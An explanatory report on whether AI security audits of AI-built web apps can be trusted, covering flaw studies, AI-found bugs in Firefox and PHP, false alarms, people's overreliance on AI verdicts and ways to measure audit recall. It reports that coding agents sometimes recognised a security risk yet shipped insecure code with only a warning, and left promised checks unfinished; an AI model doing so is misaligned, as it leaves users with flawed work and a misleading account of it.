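Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for two traces that AI coding tools leave in projects, a settings folder used by Claude Code and a line that names Lovable as a page's author. They found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials and very small or very large projects, and kept only those in which an AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of all changes and lines of code. Of the 9,041 apps that remained, 984 were web apps that anyone could reach online, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random.

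Two agents then audited every app twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. One was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other was GitHub's own agent, Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates, followed by an automated check and review by two people, reduced these to 1,186 flaws. A flaw counted only if both reviewers judged that an attacker could exploit it.

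Of the apps, 91% had at least one flaw, and the median among those was six flaws. The reviewers rated 66% of the flaws high or critical in severity. The table shows the five most common kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Apps with at least one | Share of these flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64% | 79% |
| Injection (input that runs as a command or script) | 54% | 74% |
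| Authentication failures (weak or missing login checks) | 51.5% | 71% |
| Cryptographic failures (such as badly protected secrets) | 36.5% | 79% |
| Security misconfiguration | 36.5% | 56% |

The study reports severity by flaw rather than by app, so it doesn't directly give the share of apps with a serious flaw, but its counts imply a minimum. Access control flaws appeared in 128 of the 200 apps, and only 71 of the 339 access control flaws were rated medium or low. At most 71 apps could therefore have had only medium or low access control flaws, so at least 57 (28.5% of the 200) had a serious one. The share with a serious flaw of any kind is probably much higher, because flawed apps averaged 6.5 flaws each and about two thirds of all flaws were serious.

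AI agents did the searching, so the count depends on their recall. In one of two checks on this, Deng and colleagues had two outside researchers audit 20 projects without seeing the agents' results. The researchers found nothing that the agents had missed. Deng and colleagues used the rule of three to put the miss rate below 15%, but that limit applies to the share of projects in which such a review would find something extra, not to the share of flaws missed. The check also could not detect flaws that both the agents and the researchers overlooked.

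The second check was on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure app for security training, where the agents found 95.7% of the known flaws. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) warns that models have probably read published solutions to such apps, and notes that Juice Shop has a file named after one of its challenges. Some of the flaws became public only after the models' training ended, which partly answers this objection.

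The agents also worked from public code, so they could easily miss a setting that exists only in a hosting account. This may partly explain why they placed 261 of the 339 access control flaws in server code and just one in configuration.

It is also unclear how many of the 200 apps had already been audited. Lovable's own checks may have prompted some owners to fix problems, in which case the 91% figure reflects the apps after those fixes.

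More than half of the flaws (55%) broke a security rule the app needed but the user's request had not mentioned. The clinic owner could easily ask for a booking page without adding that patients must not read each other's records. Another 4% came from tasks the AI had put off and never finished. One live app let people log in without a password check, and its login code still contained a programmer's note saying the check would be added later.

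Deng and colleagues then took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to the point before the flaw appeared, and had an agent repeat the task. With a short request like one a non-expert might write, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding an instruction to review the changes lowered this only to 23.8%, while saying that the app had to be ready for production lowered it to 11.0%. The review instruction did not mention security, so it was weaker than a request for an audit.

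Across all versions of the experiment, a flaw came back in 434 runs. In 90 of those runs, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. An owner who skips those remarks may miss the only notice of the flaw.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports a much lower figure, from a search of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. A script opened each project's home page, recorded the requests it sent, and changed them to cover all the data. The script found inadequate database rules in 170 projects (10.3%). It looked for one kind of flaw, read only home pages and never logged in, so it would have missed the clinic's flaw. The 10.3% and the 91% are therefore compatible, and neither is the exact base rate for the clinic.

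The choice of tools can distort such counts badly. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two agents build 400 web apps from 100 descriptions, then ran conventional scanners on them. The scanners that read code and package lists produced about seven findings per app for JavaScript and Python, but only 0.6 for PHP. The PHP apps may have been no safer. No tool compared their packages with lists of known flaws, and one analyser produced only four findings across all 60 PHP apps.

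Andročec also found that adding a paragraph of security requirements to the request to build an app cut the number of scanner findings by a third. The added paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the apps declared, and these can have flaws of their own. Nobody confirmed that the findings were real, so the experiment doesn't show how many apps an attacker could break into.

### Serious flaws that AI found in Firefox and PHP

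AI audits have found dangerous flaws in software that experts had examined for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes, and three Anthropic researchers confirmed it. By the time they submitted that report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

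Anthropic's AI searched nearly 6,000 Firefox files, which led to 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of the vulnerabilities high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from the search, so most of the other reports described real mistakes that were not security flaws.

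Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude automatic ways to check its work, which an audit of the clinic's site might lack. A crash is easy to check for, but the clinic's flaw doesn't cause one. Before the agent could check for it automatically, someone would have to set up test patients and tell the agent which records each may see.

The flaws in PHP were even more dangerous, because about 70% of websites use the language. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, in an OpenAI-funded audit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* confirms that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both flaws independently. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool.

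Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that AI found flaws that had been in PHP for decades. Security researchers had been sceptical of AI-generated reports because many were minor bugs or false alarms, Sabin adds. The PHP discovery is strong evidence that AI audits can find more than trivial problems.

Calif's work is weaker evidence about what a non-expert would get from the same model, because someone like the clinic owner has no expert to suggest what to ask. Calif used models that anyone could buy and no special tools, but according to its write-up, as reported by Constantin, knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) explains that Stefan Esser, a member of the firm, had found an attack in 2004 that exploited PHP's memory limit. The team asked the model about related weaknesses and had its first result within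 days.

### Why a count of discoveries does not measure coverage

Claude found 22 flaws in Firefox, but nobody knows how many Firefox had when Claude started. We therefore can't calculate the share it found (its recall), as we could in a test on a list of known flaws. The 22 would be 88% of the total if Firefox had 25 flaws and 5.5% if it had 400.

A large number of flaws found can mean that the audit was thorough, that the code was poor, or that the AI searched for a long time. If a model has found hundreds of flaws in other programs, the owner of a booking site has useful evidence that it can find flaws, but still doesn't know how many it would miss in the site.

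Critical flaws can remain in software after many successful searches, as they did in PHP. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) described a flaw that Calif had found with AI in the function that rebuilds saved data. The two critical flaws were elsewhere in PHP and came to light months later. Calif had not expected to find anything critical because, by its account, every AI lab had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of the language. Calif gives no details of those audits, so the labs may have examined different parts of the code or asked different questions.

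Someone had also come across the underlying weakness in 2020, reporting that certain long inputs could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind. Professional auditors noticed the same problem in 2024, but nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, and the developers left it unfixed. An audit that discards every finding it can't reproduce would have dropped this early sign of one of the worst flaws in PHP's history.

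An audit of a website's own code in September 2026 could also have been entirely correct and still have left the owner exposed, because these flaws were in the underlying programming language. The owner still needed the 21 October fix, and would not learn that from an old clean audit result.

OpenAI reports that, in another large effort, Trail of Bits assigned full-time engineers to search 19 open-source projects with OpenAI's models. They identified hundreds of security issues, and the projects had accepted dozens of fixes by the time of the report. The engineers also removed duplicates, filtered out false alarms and corrected severity ratings. The total therefore reflects the work of specialists using AI tools and, like the others, lacks a denominator.

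### Semgrep's test on eleven web apps

In 2025 Semgrep, which sells the static analyser of the same name, ran a test much closer to the clinic's situation than searching a browser for flaws. It had two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, audit eleven large open-source web apps written in Python. Each agent searched for six types of flaw, one at a time, and Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings by hand.

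| | Findings | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 330 | 46 (14%) | 86% |
| Codex | 115 | 21 (18%) | 82% |

The last column, which Semgrep calls a false positive rate, is the share of findings that were wrong, so precision was 14% and 18%. About 20 of the real flaws were high severity. The prompt may have added to the false alarms, because it told the agents that somebody had already reported several flaws of the same type. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, a similar hint made Claude flag more code, whether or not it was flawed.

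One of the six types was the same kind of problem the clinic had, in which a user changes a number in a request and gets someone else's record. Claude Code reported 59 of these, of which 13 were real. Codex reported five, and none were real. All ten of Claude Code's reports in one app were real, but none of its seven in another were. Many of the false reports looked correct at first, and the researchers had to test most of them on a running app to be sure, so a non-expert could not have identified the real ones just by reading the reports.

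Results also varied between runs. On one app, three runs with the same prompt produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped. The researchers also tried Anthropic's /security-review command on three whole apps, and it found only one flaw, although targeted prompts had found more. The command is meant for reviewing recent changes, so this was not a fair test of its intended use, but an owner might well run it on a whole app.

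Semgrep could not measure how many flaws the agents missed, because nobody had a full list of the flaws in these apps. The test therefore provides evidence about false alarms, but almost no evidence about whether an app is free of flaws when an agent finds none.

The models in this test are now several generations old. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison suggests that false alarms have become much rarer in Codex but still outnumber real findings in Claude Code. That comparison used different programs and grading, so it is only a rough measure of progress.

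OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives developers a recipe in which two conventional scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, examine the code first. Specialist agents then investigate each warning, and a further step validates the findings before anyone asks for repairs. This should mean fewer false alarms reach the user. But the agents start from the scanners' warnings, so they may never examine a flaw that both scanners miss, as they might miss the clinic's.

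### Serious flaws found after a scan

NetSPI, which sells security tests, ran an experiment that resembles the clinic's story. Its staff had an AI build an app for a dental practice, with appointments, X-rays, bills and separate roles for patients, receptionists, dentists and administrators. They kept their requests vague to see what the AI would do by default, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the large changes and the audits.

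They then asked the AI to review the whole codebase and suggest security improvements. The first audit found serious problems, including passwords stored in readable form. After the staff had the AI make the changes, it raised the app's security score from 1.8 to 8.6 out of 10, but neither number had a clear basis. They requested a second audit and made the changes it suggested. They ignored a third audit because it contradicted some of the earlier advice.

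Human testers then attacked the app. An ordinary user could see another user's information by changing a number in a request. A receptionist could create an administrator account and take over the whole system, although the original request for the app said receptionists may add only patients. The second audit had listed protection against misuse of the app's business rules, yet the testers could enter an insurance payment larger than the bill, which left the practice owing the patient money.

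The audits had clearly made the app safer. But the flaws that survived were the type that matters most for medical records, and an owner could not have told from the score of 8.6 that they were there. Some might have been among the findings of the third audit, which NetSPI did not act on. The experiment covers one app and a 2025 model, and NetSPI has a commercial interest in its conclusion that owners should pay for human testing.

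On 20 March 2025, Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, first found exposed data in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Lovable released a built-in security scan on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a database table had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct. A scan like that would have passed the clinic's patient table.

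Palmer tested Linkable again a month after the release. The site's rules now seemed to work for requests from logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the part of the request that identified the user, the database returned everyone's records. It also accepted a new record marked as paid, although no one had paid. A Lovable employee maintained the site, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the flaw.

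Palmer does not state that anyone had run the scan on Linkable, so this case does not show, as is often assumed, that an app passed the scan and was then found to be insecure. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* doesn't settle the matter, because it covers Lovable only up to 15 April 2025, before the scan existed. Palmer's account supports the narrower claim that the first version of the scan, as Palmer describes it, could not have detected a faulty rule. Lovable has since added checks that read the app's code, so this criticism may no longer apply.

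Cases like these reach the public because something went wrong. If an app gets a clean verdict and a human tester then finds nothing, nobody has much reason to write about it. Vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, announce the flaws their models find and gain little from describing a search that missed one. The clinic owner therefore can't learn from either kind of account how often a clean verdict is wrong.

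Measuring how often apps with a clean verdict still have vulnerabilities would require thoroughly searching a random sample of apps that had just received one. Deng and colleagues already have most of this method. They sampled 200 apps at random, but from live apps in general, and did not record what any earlier audit had told the owners.

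## Experiments on how people respond to an audit's verdict

The effect of a clean verdict on security depends on whether the clinic owner then opens the site to patients or first pays a developer to check it. Whether a verdict is right or wrong matters little if the owner disregards it. The ideal experiment would give owners a mix of right and wrong verdicts on their own apps and record what they did next, but nobody appears to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from people who judged suspicious emails, changed computer settings or wrote code with an AI's help.

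### Wrong clean verdicts on emails

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how security analysts respond when an AI wrongly clears a malicious email. Professional analysts each classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. A group of 56 saw a verdict and a short explanation from Microsoft's AI agent with every email, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted errors by including in each analyst's set one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged.

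| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it judged correctly | Control group judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong (false alarm) | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong (miss) | 54% | 83% |

An agent's wrong "not malicious" verdict raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%. The analysts knew that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right only about 95% of the time, and they earned four points for recognising a malicious email but one for recognising a harmless one. The agent's "malicious" verdicts, right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference.

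Trusting the agent's clean verdicts also reduced the analysts' own false alarms. Suppose the agent clears 100 emails, of which 95 are harmless and 5 malicious. At the rates in the table, analysts without the agent would wrongly flag about 33 of the harmless emails and miss about 0.9 of the malicious ones. With the agent, they would wrongly flag 13 and miss 2.3. Total errors would fall by more than half, but missed malicious emails, the errors that matter most to someone with patient records to protect, would more than double. An overall accuracy figure would not show that increase.

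Some of the effect may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had flagged, so the wrongly cleared one came later, among 19 harmless ones, whereas the control group saw all the emails in random order. Bono, who works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, argues that people don't need to review the emails the agent clears because they mostly agree with it anyway. But the analysts caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails, all of which would be missed without a review.

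These analysts had the email in front of them and knew how to examine it. The clinic owner is not looking at the database rule and would not know how to examine it, so they would probably catch far fewer wrong verdicts.

### Non-experts who ask a chatbot

People who are not security professionals can gain from an AI's help. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails and 24 judge records of network traffic, with a few people doing both. Each person did part of the task without help, either first or last, and the rest with a chatbot. None were security analysts, though many had doctorates and everyone in the network task was studying or researching cybersecurity. With the chatbot, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions in the network traffic.

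Participants accepted the chatbot's suggestions more readily when it sounded definite, whether or not it was right. It is uncertain how much the chatbot helped, because each person judged only two or three cases with it. Everyone in the network task also worked alone first, so they may have improved through practice. The researchers had instructed the network chatbot to treat every event as potentially malicious, which a chatbot asked "is my app secure?" has usually not been told to do.

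Distrust doesn't necessarily protect a user who has no other source of advice. In the experiment by Lit and colleagues, participants couldn't go online to check the chatbot's advice about computer settings. Most followed at least some of its bad advice, although their responses showed distrust in 17 of the 28 cases the researchers classified. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

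People recognised bad advice mainly on subjects they already knew. Five of the six who rated the advice to weaken or disable the automatic screen lock distrusted it. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds safer but contradicts standard recommendations. Wrong menu directions also lowered trust, because participants could see that a button wasn't where the chatbot had said, but they couldn't see that a firewall setting was unsafe. The clinic owner may likewise trust an AI because the booking page works, even though a working page doesn't show who can read the database.

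### Secure code and the belief that it is secure

In the best-known experiment on AI and false confidence, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Of these, 33 could use an AI assistant built on an early OpenAI model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the share of fully secure solutions on four of the tasks.

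| Task | With the AI assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Keep a program inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth task, in the language C, were mixed. But on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Participants whose solutions were insecure also trusted the assistant more than those whose solutions were secure, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the folder task.

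The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the table suggests. After the researchers accounted for experience and security training, the overall difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points of that group's results.

Later experiments have mostly not found the same harm. In the largest, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a web app with logins. Some used the free version of Google's Gemini, some the paid version and some no AI. They checked each app for five kinds of flaw and found no significant difference between the groups. Developers with more programming experience did write more secure code. The experiment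 was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of AI, but it could have missed a small one.

Jost and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with AI introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it. In the other, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with AI on the harder of two problems, but AI had no effect on the easier one. The original finding about insecure code therefore doesn't hold for AI assistants in general, and the assistant tested in that study is long obsolete.

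The finding about confidence matters more for an audit, because an owner who believes the site is secure has no reason to look further. Participants without security experience also accepted the AI's output more readily. On the database task, they copied 25% of its outputs into their solutions, compared with 7% for participants with security experience. But all the participants could program, and they were judging code they had worked on themselves, not receiving an audit's verdict on a finished app.

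*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes plans for a better test of repairs. People will fix vulnerabilities with and without AI, and hidden security tests will check whether a repair that seems to work has removed the flaw. Only a small pilot has taken place.

### Warnings that people ignore

A user can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning. False alarms make this more likely because people learn from them that warnings are usually wrong, an effect often called warning fatigue. In Semgrep's test, 86% of Claude Code's findings were false alarms. At that rate, if the clinic owner paid a developer to check five findings picked at random, there would be a 47% chance that none was real. The owner could then reasonably stop paying for checks, and might miss a flaw that exposes patients' records.

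Experiments on email security give some indirect support for this. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment on rewards and punishments for people who report suspicious emails. Rewards led people to report more real attacks but also more harmless emails, while punishments reduced both. Having to pay a developer because of a false alarm may work like a punishment and make the clinic owner slower to act on real findings too. The same review describes a study of tools that detect fraudulent websites, in which people who relied more on the tool were better at avoiding those sites.

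*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether people notice attacks while using AI agents. Only 24% of users noticed the security disclaimer at the start. About 76% said they check the AI's work, but one explained that this meant looking for simple syntax errors and trusting the AI with the logic. People with professional knowledge of the subject noticed attacks less often than other users. The researchers suggest that these users focused on the quality of the agent's output and overlooked how it was working.

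Neither result measures fatigue, since the email experiment changed rewards and the agent experiment showed people a disclaimer only once. Any estimate of how many false alarms an owner will tolerate is still a guess. Measuring fatigue would require giving non-experts a long run of false alarms followed by a real finding, then comparing their response with that of people who had seen few false alarms.

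Some people reject work because an AI did it. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between repairs for security flaws. When participants learned that an AI had written the repair they chose, they tended to switch to the human-written one, regardless of technical merit. These participants could read code and had an alternative. The clinic owner often has only the AI's repair, so the same prejudice might leave the flaw unrepaired.

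A correct answer that little needs doing may also not convince people. While it was still giving good advice, Lit and colleagues' chatbot told one participant that the firewall's default settings should be fine. The participant found this unhelpful and felt unable to finish the task.

### Phrases and numbers that express doubt

If an AI is unsure of its verdict, it could tell the owner so. Experiments have tested whether this helps, but they used medical questions and quizzes, so applying their results to security takes some guesswork.

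In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without such phrases, and their own answers were right more often (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

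Wrong answers did less harm when the AI expressed doubt, but they still did some. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without any expression of doubt were right 33% of the time, while people with no AI were right 65% of the time. People in the group that saw first-person doubt were right 52% of the time when the wrong answer included it. Over the whole test, people without the AI did slightly better than any group that had it.

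The phrases appeared at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They still improved participants' accuracy overall because the AI was wrong so often that any extra caution helped. In the group that saw first-person doubt, the phrase lowered participants' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. By these rough figures, random doubt would do more harm than good if the AI were wrong less than about a quarter of the time. To help its readers, an audit that is usually right would therefore have to express doubt about the verdicts that are more likely to be wrong.

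Small differences in an AI's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for trivia questions by varying the phrases people saw.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

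The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 responses. Even so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is large for two phrases that an AI might use interchangeably. People relied more on an answer with no claim of certainty than on one that said "pretty sure", so they seem to take a plain statement, such as "Your app looks secure", as a fairly confident one.

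Expressing uncertainty in numbers has not worked better so far. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the design of the medical experiment and tested 192 people, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. It compared answers without any measure of uncertainty with three ways of showing it.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
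| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A percentage for each step of the argument | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more, and showing percentages for each step reduced the share of questions for which they ran a web search from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that the detailed display seemed informative enough to replace outside checking. That would be bad for the clinic owner, who needs an outside check more than a more detailed view of the AI's assessment.

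This experiment didn't test phrases like "I'm not sure, but", so it doesn't contradict the experiment that did. Its percentages came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and models often state high confidence in wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the kind of number an owner can get by asking a chatbot, and a well-calibrated number might do better.

### Explanations that the reader cannot check

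An owner who can't read code might judge an audit's verdict by its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge AI answers this way, using exam questions and trivia. Its 301 participants read an AI's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When the explanations were ordinary ones, these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

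Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising wrong answers. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance. An owner who asks the AI to explain a clean verdict in more detail may therefore feel more reassured without learning anything about whether it is right.

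Participants rarely improved on the AI's answers. On the exam questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but didn't help them answer more questions correctly, because they still didn't know the right answer. The clinic owner is better placed, since someone who recognises a doubtful verdict can hire a developer without knowing where the flaw is.

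Research on other kinds of decision has found similar results. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. In another, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to work on the problem before seeing the AI's answer, although this took more effort. The same paper describes 22 professional analysts who checked an AI's data analyses. They started with what the tool had done and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something looked wrong, and nothing looks wrong when an audit falsely reports no problems.

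Bono's email experiment shows that people can accept a wrong verdict even when its explanation was written for a different email. Bono created the agent's false clean verdicts by attaching explanations written for harmless emails. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Nearly half of the analysts' judgements on such emails were wrong, although the analysts could examine the links and attachments themselves. No group saw verdicts without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the explanation from that of the verdict.

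An explanation is more useful when it includes something the reader already knows or can test. The people who rejected the screen lock advice knew enough to see that it was wrong. Similarly, a clinic owner who reads in an audit's explanation that receptionists are meant to see only their own appointments will recognise the mistake at once. But the owner can't tell whether a statement like "row-level security is enabled on all tables" is true, or whether enabling it is enough.

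## How a report should state what it does not know

Companies that sell AI audits usually warn that their tools can miss flaws. These warnings are often far from the verdict, and few include anything specific to the owner's site.

### What the products say

When a scan finds nothing, Lovable shows "No issues found" on the screen and warns only in its documentation that scans can miss risks. The screen also shows whether a scan has never run, covers the current version of the app or is out of date. Package vulnerabilities become findings only if they are rated critical. Those rated high or medium appear in a separate list, so Lovable could show "No issues found" for an app with several entries in that list.

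Anthropic and OpenAI give more detail, mostly in pages for developers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* explains that the scanner writes its threat model from the code, so it can miss how the app is deployed. For its simpler /security-review command, Anthropic says automated reviews should "complement, not replace" existing practices and manual reviews. OpenAI's help page for Codex Security describes how the tool reduces false positives but doesn't mention missed flaws.

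OpenAI's instructions for reading a scan are better. Its *Run a Codex Security scan* tells users to confirm which version and area the tool scanned, then read what it reviewed and what it put off, before looking at the findings. Each finding comes with its remaining uncertainty. Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, which reproduces OpenAI's documentation for the command-line version, adds that an incomplete scan ends with an error code, so that an automated system can't mistake it for a pass. The clinic owner typed a question into a chat, so the answer comes without any of these safeguards.

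The companies' terms are much more cautious than their descriptions of the products.

| Company | How it describes the product | What its terms tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | People who build alone don't need to know how to audit a database | Don't rely on AI output without independent review and testing |
| Anthropic | Claude reasons through code "like a skilled security researcher" | Don't rely on outputs without independently confirming them |
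| OpenAI | Codex Security works more like a security researcher than a traditional scanner | Don't use output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice |

The middle column comes from Lovable's and Anthropic's marketing and from OpenAI's help page. The right-hand column comes from Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). These are general terms, and large customers may negotiate different ones.

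Unlike a developer, the clinic owner can't follow the advice in the right-hand column, yet the terms make them responsible for checking the AI's answer.

The terms also leave most of the cost of a missed flaw with the owner. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. Codex Security is a research preview, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer preview services "as-is". Liability is one of the conditions that can keep sellers honest when buyers can't judge the work, and OpenAI accepts very little of it. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, fairly describes Anthropic's code scanner as a useful analysis capability, "not an assurance system", so it doesn't provide the assurance the clinic owner wanted.

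### What an informative report contains

A useful report first states what the audit did and did not examine. According to *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI*, one of the scanner's output files lists the areas reviewed, left out or postponed, along with open questions, and marks coverage as complete, partial or unknown. A report should also explain what "complete" means. In a worked example with conventional scanners, OpenAI points out that complete coverage means the tools scanned the chosen files, not that they checked for every type of vulnerability. One of those scanners used only five rules.

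The report should also name the threats it considered, because they determine what counts as a flaw. An audit that treats everyone with a login as trusted staff would not flag the clinic's database rule. Lovable's scanner similarly lowers some findings from "Critical" to "Warning" when only members of the owner's workspace can open the app and an attacker would have to sign in first. That is reasonable for an internal tool, but the owner should know that the lower rating assumes restricted access, in case they later open the app to the public.

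The report should also state what the AI assumed about live settings. If the AI read only the code, it may have assumed that the database enforces certain rules or that the server has no special privileges. A developer can then check each assumption. Some are simple enough for the owner to correct, such as an assumption about whether receptionists may read patients' complaints.

The most valuable number would be the audit's measured recall on comparable systems for each type of flaw. An average across all types could mislead the clinic, since an audit might find most exposed passwords but few faulty access rules. None of the product documentation described above gives recall by type. If the vendor has not measured recall on similar apps, the report should state that.

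If the AI ran the audit several times, the report should give the number of runs and how many of them produced each finding. Users can set OpenAI's deep scan to stop after, for example, three runs that find nothing new. But if the AI has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, three independent runs will all miss it 73% of the time. Stopping there may be sensible given the cost, but it doesn't mean the search has found everything.

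A date and a version help readers judge whether a result is still relevant. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes a record saved with every report, which gives the version of the code scanned, the level of effort and how thoroughly the tool verified the results. The code version matters because a clean result doesn't cover code added later. OpenAI's scanner also records the model it used, which matters because a newer model may find flaws that an older one missed.

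A report should also state what is unknown about previous findings. When OpenAI's tool compares two scans, it does not count a missing finding as resolved if the later scan was incomplete or didn't cover the same area. Anthropic's hosted scanner keeps a finding closed once a user has dismissed it, even if a later scan reports it again, so a report should list dismissed findings for anyone who takes over the site. Wheeler collects evidence that AI repairs are often incomplete, so the report should also call a repair "attempted" until someone has tested it.

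Finally, a report needs "could not determine" as a possible result, alongside "flaw found" and "no flaw found". An owner can take undetermined cases to another tool or to a person, as Rathnasuriya and Yang propose for models, but only if the report identifies them and doesn't count them as passes.

### Planting flaws to measure recall

An audit's recall on other people's apps may not apply to the clinic's site. Someone can measure recall for the site itself by planting known flaws in a copy and counting how many the audit finds. This method is called *error seeding*.

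A developer would make a private copy of the site with invented patients and the same database rules, add ten flaws and keep a list of them. The AI must not see the list, the original site or the project's history, since any of these would reveal the changes. It should get the same request and access as in the real audit. The developer would then compare the AI's report with the list and check whether any other findings are real.

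Suppose the audit finds 7 of the 10 planted flaws and 5 real flaws that were already on the site. If it finds original flaws as often as planted ones, those 5 are about 70% of the original flaws. The site then had about 7 original flaws (5 divided by 0.7), and about 2 are still hidden. Capture–recapture uses the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population, with marked animals in place of planted flaws.

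The estimate is rough because the developer planted only ten flaws. The 95% interval for recall runs from 35% to 93%. If recall was 93%, the site would have had about 5 original flaws, so probably none or one would remain. If it was 35%, the site would have had about 14, with 9 still hidden. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores that chance also affected which original flaws the audit found. If the developer had planted 100 flaws and the audit had found 70, the recall interval would narrow to 60–79%, but a small booking site may not have room for 100 realistic flaws.

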